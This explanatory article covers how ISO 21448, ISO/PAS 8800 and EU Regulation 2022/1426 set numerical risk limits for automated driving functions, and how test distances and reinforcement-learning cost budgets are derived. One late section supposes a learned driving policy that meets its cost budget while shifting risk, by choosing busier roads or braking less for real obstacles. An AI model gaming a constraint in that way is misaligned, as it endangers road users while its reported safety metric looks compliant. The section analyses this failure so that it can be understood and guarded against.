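# Quantitative acceptance criteria for machine-learned driving functions under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

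## How the standards define acceptable risk, and what a cost constraint is

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, which cover road vehicles whose driving functions can cause harm while working exactly as built. They matter most for functions that use machine learning, because a trained model gives some wrong answers even when nothing in the vehicle has failed. A manufacturer therefore has to argue that the remaining risk is low enough, and the argument often relies on a numerical limit, such as a maximum rate of injuries per hour. Engineers who train driving functions by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, instead limit the cost that the function may accumulate per trip. Whether the risk limit can be restated as a cost limit depends on what each one measures.

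A car with automatic emergency braking may brake hard because its software classifies the edge of a bridge's shadow as an obstacle, and the car behind may then run into it. No component is faulty in this case, since the camera delivered a correct image, the processor ran its program without error, and the brakes worked as commanded. ISO 21448 includes unneeded braking among its examples. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that it falls under the standard because drivers cannot generally avoid the resulting rear-end collision, which is not harmless.

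### Faults, insufficiencies and AI components

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, offers little help with the shadow. It dates from 2011, and its second edition, published in December 2018, is still in force. The hardware volume of that edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2018), covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems and expressly excludes their nominal performance. The third-edition draft of the same volume, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2026), keeps this exclusion and went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026.

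Engineers who apply ISO 26262 list the ways a function can malfunction and grade each dangerous result on three scales. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) gives these as severity of injury (S0 to S3), exposure to the situation (E0 to E4), and controllability, meaning how well an average driver could still avoid the harm (C0 to C3, with C3 the worst). If no grade is zero, the engineers add them up. The highest possible sum, 10, gives Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D, which carries the strictest requirements. Sums of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. In a self-driving car, the person on board may be unable to intervene, so engineers generally grade controllability as C3, which raises the ASIL.

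ISO 26262 sets hourly targets for random hardware failures. Texas Instruments' *Types of Faults and Quantitative Random Hardware Failure Metrics* (2020) lists them as at most 10 FIT for ASIL D and at most 100 FIT for ASIL B and C. One FIT ("failure in time") is one failure in 10⁹ hours, so 10 FIT is 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in a hundred million hours. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) gives the metric's full name in the standard's second edition as the average probability of failure per hour over the item's operational lifetime. According to the chipmaker Infineon, manufacturers may instead examine each possible hardware cause of a safety violation separately.

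The shadow does not count toward this figure, because the calculation covers only random failures, such as a transistor wearing out. It leaves out systematic failures, which come from design and include all software errors. The 10⁻⁸ figure is also not a measure of how much harm society should tolerate. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that ISO 26262 never states the risk acceptance criteria behind its integrity levels. According to Schildbach, the failure rates are development goals that finished systems far surpass, and they would generally be too lax as criteria for accepting automated vehicles.

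ISO 26262 deals with design errors by having engineers repair them, but this does not work for perception errors such as the misread shadow. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the approach behind BMW's traffic-jam driving system, gives the example of a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. No current perception system meets this requirement every time. Engineers can make violations rarer, but intensive testing will always find another, so a rule that every known error must be removed can never be satisfied.

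ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). ISO began work on it in 2016, issued a preliminary version in 2019 and published the full standard in June 2022. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) describes SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from an incomplete specification or from a system that performs less well than its task demands. The introduction lists wrong perception, poor robustness to changing conditions and unexpected decisions as causes, and singles out machine learning as a technology for which they matter. The standard applies to automation levels 1 (driver assistance) to 5 (full automation) and includes reasonably foreseeable misuse. It excludes cyberattacks, deliberate abuse and the faults that ISO 26262 covers. The working draft of a second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026),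 entered its study phase on 3 July 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), extends the same concern to the AI components inside the vehicle, concentrating on machine learning. PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, a form that ISO uses for guidance short of a full International Standard. The document addresses the vehicle-level risk that arises when an AI component gives inadequate outputs, and it also covers the component's systematic errors and random hardware errors. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. Two parts of a full standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on definitions, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), on general requirements, entered ISO's work programme on 7 October 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already broken down a risk limit for the whole vehicle into performance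 figures for the AI component. Werling and colleagues object that nobody has yet done this for cars driving without supervision, because ISO 21448 calls for the breakdown but is vague about how to carry it out.

### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

ISO 21448 distinguishes an acceptance criterion, defined as a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk", from a validation target, defined as a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met". For example, a manufacturer might set the acceptance criterion that unneeded braking may injure at most one person per ten million hours of driving. The validation target could then be the distance, some hundreds of thousands of kilometres, that the manufacturer must test-drive without any such braking.

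The injury rate is a property of the car on the road, whether or not anyone tests it. The test distance is the amount of evidence required, and it depends on choices independent of the car, namely the test method, the statistical model, and the significance level α, which is the tolerated chance that an unacceptable system passes. If a manufacturer lowers α from 5% to 1%, raising confidence from 95% to 99%, it has to drive further, but the tolerable injury rate doesn't change. A car can also reach the required distance by luck even though its injury rate is above the tolerable one.

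The acceptance criterion and the validation target need not count the same event. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) analyses ISO 21448 and traces the chain of events that leads to harm. In the shadow example, the low sun and the bridge are the triggering condition, which starts the chain. The hard braking is the hazardous behaviour. It becomes dangerous when another car follows closely, and the harm is a neck injury to someone in that car. A dented bumper does not count, since "harm" in these standards means injury to people. A criterion for residual risk concerns the harm, but a validation target may count events at any stage of the chain, and test drivers see unneeded braking far more often than injuries. ISO 21448 includes a worked example of one such target for emergency braking.

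Putze and colleagues found that ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour", although it uses the term in its definitions of hazard and triggering condition. They propose to define it as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and to define a hazard simply as a potential source of harm. The definition matters because a rate means little until people agree on which events to count. Werling and colleagues mention that one lane-keeping failure per thousand hours could be acceptable in a car with an attentive driver. That rate is a hundred thousand times the ASIL D hardware figure, but the two do not conflict, because the lane-keeping failure is a mild drift that the driver corrects, while the hardware figure concerns failures that violate a safety goal.

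### Where the number comes from

ISO 21448 names four rationales from which a manufacturer may derive an acceptance criterion, and it leaves room for others.

The first is *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), French for "overall at least as good". It requires a new system to carry no more risk than comparable systems already in use, so the manufacturer can reuse the criterion that an established system has met. This works for an improved version of a familiar system, but the first car of its kind may have no established system to compare with.

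A positive risk balance compares the system with human drivers. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes a glossary that defines the term as lower remaining risk in traffic, including fewer crashes on average than an average human driver has. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes it as the criterion now drawing the most attention and connects it with the recommendations of a German ethics commission in June 2017. Crash statistics come from the situations human drivers get into, and *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) cautions that automated vehicles may behave differently enough for such data to fit them badly.

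The ALARP principle requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". The manufacturer adds safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This requires a study of feasible measures, with accident statistics in a lesser role. The process determines the final level of risk, so ALARP is closer to a stopping rule than to a threshold, and two companies with different technology could stop at different levels.

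Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the rate at which people die of internal causes, such as disease, in the age group where that rate is lowest. A new technology must not add noticeably to that rate. Because the benchmark comes from population statistics and does not depend on driving, an engineer can use it to set a limit for a system that has no predecessor or human counterpart. However, someone has to decide how much a single technology may add, as a share of that small natural risk, and the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

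ISO 21448 permits both qualitative and quantitative acceptance criteria and sets no number for a tolerable rate of harm or a test distance. Putze and colleagues checked the three clauses where one would expect a duty to quantify, which cover hazard evaluation, analysis of triggering conditions and validation planning, and found no such duty. The standard gives all four rationales as examples of quantitative criteria, so it encourages quantification but does not require it. This freedom matters legally because German approval rules treat compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

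The standard requires the manufacturer to show both that the residual risk is below the acceptance criterion and that no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. A car that regularly overlooks wheelchair users would therefore fail, even if it were safer than human drivers overall.

### Policies, episodes and cost budgets

In reinforcement learning, the rule that software learns is a policy: it maps what the vehicle observes to what the vehicle does, for instance how hard to brake. Training proceeds in episodes, bounded runs such as a trip or a simulated junction crossing. At each time step *t* of an episode the software receives a reward *r*ₜ, perhaps for progress towards the destination. In the safety-minded version it also incurs a cost *c*ₜ for unsafe events. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*,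 describe the standard model, the constrained Markov decision process. In its simplest form, with *T* as the last time step, the problem is to find the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

E is the expected value, the average over all the ways an episode could unfold under the policy. The budget *d* is the highest average cost per episode that the policy may incur. Setting a budget lets the designer state the tolerance directly and leaves the algorithm to find the exchange rate between minutes saved and collisions caused. If the designer instead subtracted the cost from the reward, they would have to guess that rate.

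Because the constraint limits the average cost per trip, it does not distinguish between policies that distribute the same total cost differently across trips. If each harsh braking has a cost of 1, a policy that brakes harshly once every ten trips has J_C = 0.1. A policy that brakes harshly ten times on every hundredth trip, and never on the others, also has J_C = 0.1.

The meaning of J_C depends on how the designer assigns the cost. Suppose each time step in which the car touches another road user costs 1, and the car collides in one episode out of a thousand and stays in contact for twenty steps. J_C is then 0.02, twenty times the probability of a collision. According to Wachi and colleagues, the probability of entering an unsafe state during an episode is at most the expected number of time steps spent in such states. Limiting this expected number therefore also limits the probability,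 but it may rule out policies that are well within the probability limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version of this result for the common practice of discounting, which multiplies a cost by a factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step that has passed. With discounting, the probability can exceed its limit by a small amount, which approaches zero as γ approaches 1. Discounting reduces later costs more. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 100 counts as only 0.37.

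Both discrepancies disappear if costs do not shrink and the episode ends at the first collision. Let *c*ₜ be 1 at the step where the collision happens and 0 at every other step. The total over an episode can then take only two values, 1 if the car collides and 0 if it does not, and its average is

$$J_C(\pi) = 1 \cdot P_{\pi}(\text{collision}) + 0 \cdot P_{\pi}(\text{no collision}) = P_{\pi}(\text{collision}) .$$

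*Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same step in general form, expressing the probability of any event as the expected value of a variable that is 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise. With this cost, J_C is the probability of a collision per episode, and a budget of *d* = 0.0001 allows at most one collision in ten thousand episodes on average.

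## The emergency braking example in ISO 21448

The number chosen for a cost budget must be justified. Annex C of ISO 21448 works through the derivation of one such number, for automatic emergency braking. ISO (2022) labels the annex informative, so a manufacturer may follow it or argue some other way. The derivation starts from national crash statistics and ends with a distance that test drivers must cover without a false activation, which is hard braking when nothing required it.

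### The benchmark distance

Under the annex, the remaining risk is acceptable if false activations are no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. The annex gives no rationale. Betschinske and colleagues, who reconstruct the calculation step by step, interpret the criterion as a positive risk balance, in which emergency braking must not cause more rear-end collisions than it could prevent, since preventing them is its purpose.

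Comparing one false activation with one crash is strict, because a false activation with no car close behind usually only startles the driver. But the comparison is lenient in using the total number of collisions, which overstates the function's benefit because emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision.

The benchmark is the average distance that human drivers cover between two rear-end collisions,

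$$B = \frac{M}{A},$$

where *M* is the distance that all vehicles travel in a year and *A* is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. Take an invented country, whose figures are all made up, where vehicles travel 500 billion km a year and have 250,000 rear-end collisions. Then *B* is 2 million km. Where the statistics are uncertain, the annex suggests the upper bound for *M* and the lower bound for *A*. Both choices lengthen *B* and make the target harder to meet.

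The manufacturer chooses the safety factor κ₁, which sets how much stricter the criterion is than the human benchmark. The standard requires it to be at least 1. In many rear-end collisions the driver in front braked for a good reason, which makes them a poor benchmark for unjustified braking. The correction factor κ₂, which is smaller than 1, removes these collisions from the statistics. Engineers estimate their share, for instance by simulation. If only 40% of the collisions in the invented country followed unjustified braking, *A* would fall to 100,000 and *B* would rise to 5 million km. Betschinske and colleagues suggest a further factor for the collisions that emergency braking cannot prevent. The examples below leave out all these factors, so the acceptance criterion A_H is 1/*B*, or one collision per 2 million km.

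The preliminary edition of the standard (ISO, 2019), since withdrawn, contains an earlier version of the calculation. It multiplied the number of passenger cars by their average yearly distance to obtain *M*, and did so separately for each speed limit because the consequences of a false activation depend heavily on speed. The edition also stated the moral premise that the public accepts any collision rate below the existing one. That premise is open to doubt, since people may tolerate crashes caused by other drivers and still object to the same number caused by a product. ISO also cautioned that even when a car meets the target, a false activation on the road calls for a separate judgement about countermeasures.

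### The zero-event test

To derive a validation target from A_H, the annex models false activations as a Poisson process, the standard model for rare events that occur independently, one at a time, and at a constant average rate. If the true rate is *R* per kilometre, the probability of driving τ kilometres without a false activation is e^(−*R*τ).

The test begins from the pessimistic hypothesis that the car is worse than acceptable, *R* > A_H. Such a car can still get through the drive by luck, and its chance of doing so is less than e^(−A_H·τ). The manufacturer chooses τ so that this chance is no greater than α:

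$$e^{-A_H \tau} \le \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tau = -\frac{\ln(\alpha)}{A_H} .$$

For α = 0.05, −ln(α) is almost exactly 3, so the drive has to cover three times the tolerable average distance between events. In the invented country, that is about 6 million km without a false activation.

In ISO 21448, unlike in the formula above, α is the confidence, so the standard's formula is −ln(1 − α) divided by the rate. Substituting a confidence of 0.95 for α in the formula above gives a test distance of about 103,000 km, which is 58 times too short.

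The standard does not prescribe a confidence level. In the 2019 text, ISO noted that τ equals 1/λ, where λ is the target rate, at a confidence of 63%, so a car exactly at the limit would pass more than one time in three. Betschinske and colleagues give the current standard's figure as 67% and calculate that 99% confidence would require 4.6 times the distance. However, 4.6 is the increase from 63% confidence, and the increase from 67% would be a factor of about 4.2.

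High confidence also makes the test harder for good cars to pass. A car that brakes falsely at half the tolerable rate passes the 6-million-km test only 22% of the time. At a tenth of the tolerable rate, it passes 74% of the time, and for a 90% chance of passing, its rate must be about 1/28 of the tolerable rate. If a false activation occurs, the car fails. Depending on how severe the event was, the manufacturer modifies the system and starts a new test. The manufacturer may not simply extend the failed test, because each extension gives an unacceptable car another chance to pass by luck.

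A manufacturer can instead decide beforehand to tolerate *k* events. The required distance τₖ then follows from

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{i}}{i!} \le \alpha, \qquad \lambda = A_H\,\tau_k .$$

With one permitted event and α = 0.05, the required drive increases to about 9.5 million km. The car with a tenth of the tolerable event rate now passes 92% of the time, so the longer test makes a good product less likely to fail by chance.

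### What the test drive has to resemble, and what counts as false

A constant rate is a strong assumption. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) applies a deliberately simple braking function to drone recordings of real traffic. The function would have braked partially when a predicted collision was less than 1.6 seconds away and fully at 0.6 seconds. After excluding events where the recording ended too early, the researchers counted 169 activations in 602 km of driving at intersections and none in 35,961 km on motorways. Some of these activations were justified, and a production system would brake far less often. Still, the contrast means a rate per kilometre holds only for a particular mix of roads, and a manufacturer who collects the 6 million km mainly on motorways will have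 done little to test the function.

The 2019 text included a sample specification for such a mix. In it, 35% of the driving was at night and 15% at dusk, 60% was at speeds up to 40 km/h, and fog, snow and heavy rain accounted for 5% each. ISO also noted that drivers mostly repeat a few routes. This makes the assumption of independent events less plausible, because a commuter whose route passes under a bridge that triggers a false activation may experience the same one every sunny morning.

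Someone also has to decide which activations were false. On a test track, it is known in advance whether the system should brake, but on the road, the driver or the system often intervenes before anyone can see what would have happened. According to Betschinske and Peters, the literature contains competing definitions of a required intervention. Under one, the user would have expected the braking. Under another, the situation was dangerous by some measure, and under a third, a collision would otherwise have been inevitable. Engineers often leave the decision to human labellers, who can disagree. A labeller may also approve of braking for a nonexistent "ghost object" because the scene looked critical for some other reason.

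Their alternative is a fixed rule. It calculates where the car would have been if it had kept its acceleration and stayed on the path it actually took, and compares this with the recorded movement of the other road user. The activation counts as justified only if the two would have collided. The researchers designed the rule so that it may classify justified braking as false but should not classify false braking as justified. That suits a safety argument, but in a zero-event test, one misclassified activation after 5 million km can force the manufacturer to start again.

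### From collisions back to false activations

So far the test has treated every false activation as though it were a collision. The annex also shows how to drop this assumption. It follows the chain from behaviour to harm and gives each link a probability:

$$A_H = R_{HB} \cdot P(E \mid HB) \cdot P(C \mid E) \cdot P(S \mid C) .$$

R_HB is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour, here false activations per kilometre. P(E|HB) is the probability that the circumstances allow harm when the behaviour occurs. For false braking, another vehicle must be following closely enough. P(C|E) is the probability that the people involved cannot control the situation, for example because the following driver reacts too late. P(S|C) is the probability that the outcome is at least as severe as the harm named in the criterion. These three probabilities correspond to the exposure, controllability and severity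 scales of ISO 26262, and dividing A_H by their product gives R_HB.

In the invented country, suppose that a car is following closely in 20% of false activations, and that its driver fails to stop in time in 5% of those cases. The criterion counts every rear-end collision, so P(S|C) is 1. The product is 0.01, so one false activation in 100 leads to a collision. The car may therefore brake falsely once per 20,000 km, and driving about 60,000 km without a false activation is enough to demonstrate this at 95% confidence.

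| Confidence | False activations allowed in the test | Distance if every false activation counts as a collision | Distance if one in 100 leads to a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0 | 2.0 million km | 20,000 km |
| 95% | 0 | 6.0 million km | 60,000 km |
| 95% | 1 | 9.5 million km | 95,000 km |
| 99% | 0 | 9.2 million km | 92,000 km |

The saving depends on the figure of one in 100. If the true figure is one in 20, a car that brakes falsely once per 20,000 km causes a collision every 400,000 km, five times the tolerable rate, and the road test would not reveal this. Betschinske and colleagues note that the decomposition includes no confidence levels for the individual probabilities. They consider the omission defensible, since many accepted benchmarks also lack confidence levels, but would prefer to see them included.

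The 2019 text obtained its figure by simulation. Two cars travel at the same speed on a straight road, and the one in front brakes for no reason, at up to 0.9 g. The simulation repeatedly draws the gap between the cars and the second driver's reaction time from known distributions, and counts the runs that end in a collision. An activation counted as hazardous if it lasted longer than 340 milliseconds when an attentive driver would have seen no need for it. The simulated function worked only between 5 and 80 km/h and could reduce speed by at most 50 km/h. Such limits affect the result because the following driver is more likely to avoid a collision when false braking is shorter or weaker. In another example from the same document, engineers limit the duration or strength of the braking for this reason. They also remove every known trigger except a moving drinks can, which they accept because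 a can seldom rolls in front of a car.

### Three faults in the decomposition

Putze and colleagues found three faults in the decomposition that go beyond the simplifications one expects of an example.

First, the probabilities lack conditions. Each factor in a chain of events should be conditioned on everything that came before it, so the last one should be P(S|C, E, HB). P(S|C) is correct only if severity depends on the loss of control and nothing earlier in the chain, which is unlikely for emergency braking. A collision after a full false braking at 80 km/h probably injures more people than the average rear-end collision, so an engineer who uses the average from crash statistics would underestimate the harm.

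The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm. Suppose the car in the invented country also tends to brake much too hard for real obstacles, and one such braking in 50 leads to a rear-end collision. If the manufacturer tests each behaviour against the full A_H, the car can pass both tests and still cause twice the tolerable number of collisions. The manufacturer therefore has to split A_H between the two behaviours. If each gets half, the limits become one false activation per 40,000 km and one excessive braking per 80,000 km. At 95% confidence, the second limit requires about 240,000 event-free kilometres, four times the original distance.

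Finally, the annex treats the conditional probabilities as known from field data, as if they were the same for any system. Putze and colleagues object that this cannot be assumed, especially for automated driving systems. Even exposure depends on the system's strategic decisions, such as its choice of route.

To repair the formula, they propose an upper bound that adds up every known path to the harm:

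$$P(H) \le \sum_{E,\,B,\,T} P(T)\; P(B \mid T)\; P(E \mid B, T)\; P(H \mid E, B, T) .$$

*T* is a triggering condition, *B* a hazardous behaviour and *H* the harm. *E* now stands for the hazardous event, the moment when the hazard meets circumstances in which it can injure someone. To bound harm of a particular severity, engineers multiply each term by the probability of that severity given the rest of its chain. The bound holds because the probability of at least one of several events is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. If paths overlap heavily, the sum may be too pessimistic. Engineers can then subtract the overlaps, but they have more terms to estimate.

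Their own example involves sheets of ice on the roof of a lorry. In one sequence of events, the automated car fails to recognise the load and does not increase its distance, and the ice slides off and hits it. In the other, the car swerves to avoid ice that is already falling, but a vehicle in the next lane leaves it no room and the ice hits it anyway. Both sequences lead to the same injury, so a limit on how often that injury occurs has to cover the sum of the two. A lorry is more likely to be ahead if the system works only behind another vehicle or only in traffic jams, and even a preference for motorways changes that probability.

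The bound is valid if the harm arises only through paths that somebody has identified. An unknown triggering condition adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is, and unknown conditions are one of the main reasons for driving test kilometres. The bound also adds work, because every probability in it can depend on the system and needs either its own validation or a reason for omitting it.

Some of these probabilities are much easier to obtain than others. Putze (2023), in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, compares traffic data, proving grounds and simulation as sources. Proving grounds and simulation suit the probability that a triggering condition produces the behaviour, and the probability that a hazardous event ends in harm. Traffic data suit exposure, P(E|B, T), for which Putze marks proving grounds and simulation as largely unsuitable. None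 of the three sources is marked as suitable for estimating how often triggering conditions occur.

### Attempts to shorten the drive

For self-driving systems, the annex's method soon requires impossibly long test distances. Betschinske and colleagues therefore reviewed ten ways to reduce the distance, including the decomposition above. For each, they asked whether its effect can be calculated, what could invalidate it, what is still needed to use it, and whether it works without knowledge of the system's internals. They describe their ratings as subjective.

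One approach, which also appears in Annex C, counts an earlier and more frequent event. Before an emergency braking function brakes falsely, it has to predict a collision that will not happen, and most such predictions do not lead to braking. If a false prediction occurs every 100 km and one in 200 leads to braking (again invented figures), the car brakes falsely once per 20,000 km, and a short drive is enough to estimate the rate of false predictions well. Each of the two estimates has its own error, and the errors add up, so two estimates at 97.5% confidence give at least 95% confidence for the product. The one-in-200 figure is harder to estimate because it takes many kilometres to measure. Engineers would like to use recordings from an earlier vehicle, but then they have to show that the new system makes the same kinds of false prediction on those recordings, and no established method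 corrects the figure if it does not.

Redundancy can also make the targets easier to meet, because if two independent channels must both fail before anything dangerous happens, each needs to meet only a modest target. This doesn't hold when the channels share a weakness, and the authors doubt that a fully independent second channel for a function as complex as emergency braking would usually be economical.

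Changing the statistical method has limited benefits. In a sequential test, the tester weighs the evidence continuously and stops as soon as it is strong enough. For α = 0.01, Betschinske and colleagues calculate that the best-known version can require less than the zero-event distance only if it also rejects good systems more than about 92% of the time. Its main advantage is that the tester can continue after an event without starting again. Bayesian methods start from a prior belief about the rate and update it with the test results. If the prior treats all rates as equally plausible, the required distance is the same as before. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative, puts more weight on rates near zero and reduces the distance in the invented country from 6 million km to about 3.8 million km. The difference comes entirely from the prior. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that switching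 to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify a shorter test, although it could one day allow experience with similar vehicles to count.

Extreme value analysis looks more promising. Engineers measure how close the car came to the unwanted event during the drive, fit a curve to the closest cases, and extrapolate to estimate how often the event would happen. In studies of collisions, this gave results consistent with traffic statistics after far less driving than the zero-event test needs. But the results are sensitive to the chosen measure of closeness, and the methods proposed for false activations need data from inside the system.

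The remaining proposals change where the test kilometres come from. Test drivers could concentrate on difficult routes if engineers correct for the resulting bias, but the review found no study that had done so for road tests. Manufacturers already replay recorded drives through new software, which avoids another road test when only the software has changed, but new sensors, or even a new mounting position, can invalidate the recordings. In scenario-based testing, engineers simulate selected situations and weight each result by how often the situation occurs in traffic, but there is no agreement on how many situations are enough.

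The review found that every approach had substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace road testing. Even scenario-based testing depends on road testing, since the scenarios and their frequencies come largely from recorded driving.

### When the driver is a learned policy

Annex C's assumption about field data is easier to defend for emergency braking than for a self-driving car. A human driver chooses the route, the lane and the speed, and the braking function intervenes only for a moment. How often another car is close behind at that moment depends mostly on human driving, so data from existing cars give a reasonable estimate. In a self-driving car, a learned policy makes all those choices, so P(E|HB) depends on the policy and can change with every round of training.

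Suppose a developer in the invented country turns the limit of one false activation per 20,000 km into a cost budget and trains a policy under it. The reward favours quick journeys, and the policy learns to prefer busy motorways, which raises the share of false activations with a car close behind from 20% to 50%. The policy still meets its budget of one false activation per 20,000 km, but one in 40 of these now leads to a collision. Collisions therefore occur every 800,000 km, two and a half times as often as the criterion allows. To meet the criterion, the budget would have to fall to one false activation per 50,000 km.

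The constraint would not reveal this, because the cost is the same whether the road behind is empty or full. The old budget could also be stricter than necessary, if the policy learns to let tailgaters pass and so lowers exposure. The other two probabilities also change with the policy, since gentler braking leaves the following driver more time.

A policy can also meet a budget on one behaviour by shifting risk to another. The easiest way to reduce false braking is to brake less often, including for real obstacles. A separate limit on late braking would address this, but both limits must fit within the same allowance if both behaviours can cause the harm in the criterion.

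Replaying old recordings does not solve the problem, because they show traffic as it developed around the previous driver. For an emergency braking function, this hardly matters until it brakes. A policy in continuous control changes the scene with every action, so after a few seconds the recorded position of the car behind may no longer match where that car would have been. Putze left open how to handle software updates after deployment, and the question recurs with each update of a policy that continues to learn. The developer would have to measure exposure again for the updated policy and derive a new budget from it. Training under the new budget may change the driving again, so the final check has to use the policy that will be deployed.

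## The European fatality threshold and the UN rule on careful human drivers

Annex C limits one kind of collision for one braking function. A driverless vehicle can hurt people in all the ways human drivers do, so a general limit for such vehicles has to count harm from every kind of crash. European Union law gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours.

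The fatality threshold appears in a footnote to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. The regulation covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area, vehicles on fixed routes between hubs, and automated valet parking. Its definition of "operational safety" closely resembles that of SOTIF and includes missed detections, shadows and sunlight as causes of hazards.

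### The footnote

Point 7.1.1 of Annex II requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them. ISO 21448 uses the same two terms. The criteria apply to the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. Where the data exist, the manufacturer must consider accident statistics, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. The footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as a possible criterion for bringing a system to market, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. A manufacturer may choose another metric or method if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar transport services.

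The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has published guidance on the regulation, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (2024). In it, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues stress that the figure, which counts everyone killed in a crash, inside or outside the vehicle, is only an example. They also accept deaths per kilometre or per trip, injury rates, collision rates, impact energy and even qualitative criteria.

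Neither the footnote nor the guidance's commentary on it shows how 10⁻⁷ follows from the accident data, but it may come from a calculation with round numbers. About 20,000 people die on EU roads each year. If the EU's roughly 250 million cars each run for 300 hours a year, that is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Counting the hours driven by lorries, vans and buses lowers the rate somewhat. By this estimate, the indicative limit is a little lower than the current fatality rate.

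The choice of hours as the unit also matters. A rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour means one death in 250 million km for a shuttle averaging 25 km/h, but one in 800 million km for a lorry at 80 km/h. A robotaxi waiting at the kerb with its system on adds hours at almost no risk, so a manufacturer who counts waiting time can lower the rate without making the driving safer.

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation but left point 7.1.1 and its footnote unchanged. The EU's legal database still listed the version of 24 March as current in July 2026. The amendment mainly concerns valet parking, for which the Commission wants to lift the cap of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. Parking systems may drive at no more than 30 km/h, and they must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross, or stand in the vehicle's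 path in its direction of travel. Expressed as a constraint, this requirement allows zero such collisions. A designer can hardly aim for zero on a motorway, but can do so in a car park, where the vehicle can drive slowly enough to stop for almost anything.

For other uses, compliance with the cap is hard to demonstrate by driving alone. Under the zero-event test, demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour at 95% confidence takes about 30 million hours without a death, or about five and a half years for a fleet of 1,500 vehicles running ten hours a day. The guidance therefore accepts simulation, the replay of recorded trips and the decomposition of failure rates as evidence, and recommends combining the results with qualitative arguments.

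### What the figure leaves out

The 10⁻⁷ figure describes the transport system as a whole, and Ciuffo and colleagues caution that it does not reflect a particular use, vehicle type or ODD. They suggest comparing a robotaxi with taxis, an automated shuttle with buses, and a hub-to-hub vehicle with lorries. The manufacturer must choose and justify the comparison. If no truly comparable data exist, the regulation does not require the manufacturer to use non-comparable data, and expert judgement may be used instead. Even good accident databases differ in their definitions and in how many crashes go unreported.

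The figure also mixes careful drivers with drunk, tired and reckless ones. Suppose, using invented shares, that careful drivers account for 90% of driving hours but only 60% of deaths. If the overall rate is 10⁻⁷, theirs is 0.67 × 10⁻⁷, and a system that just meets the indicative limit is 1.5 times as dangerous as a careful driver. Statistics on fatal crashes are especially hard to correct for this because the people involved, whether responsible or not, are not typical of competent and careful drivers.

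Ciuffo and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could compensate by setting a more ambitious threshold. They add that the public may be less tolerant of crashes by automated vehicles than of ordinary crashes, and that manufacturers might tighten their criteria over time. None of this is binding, so two manufacturers with similar vehicles could win approval under quite different limits.

### Overall risk and risk in each scenario

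The regulation defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users, that is higher than in a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Under this definition alone, lives saved in one kind of crash could offset lives lost in another. Annex III is stricter, because point 3.5.5.4.1 of its Part 2 describes a demonstration that the system does not increase risk overall compared with manual driving and does not increase it in any of the safety-relevant scenarios.

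The table uses an invented city to show why the second part matters. It gives deaths per billion hours of driving, first with human drivers and then with an automated system that reacts quickly to other cars and detects pedestrians well, but sometimes swerves into the cycle lane.

| People killed | Human drivers | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Occupants of motor vehicles | 60 | 20 |
| Pedestrians | 25 | 8 |
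| Cyclists | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 58 |

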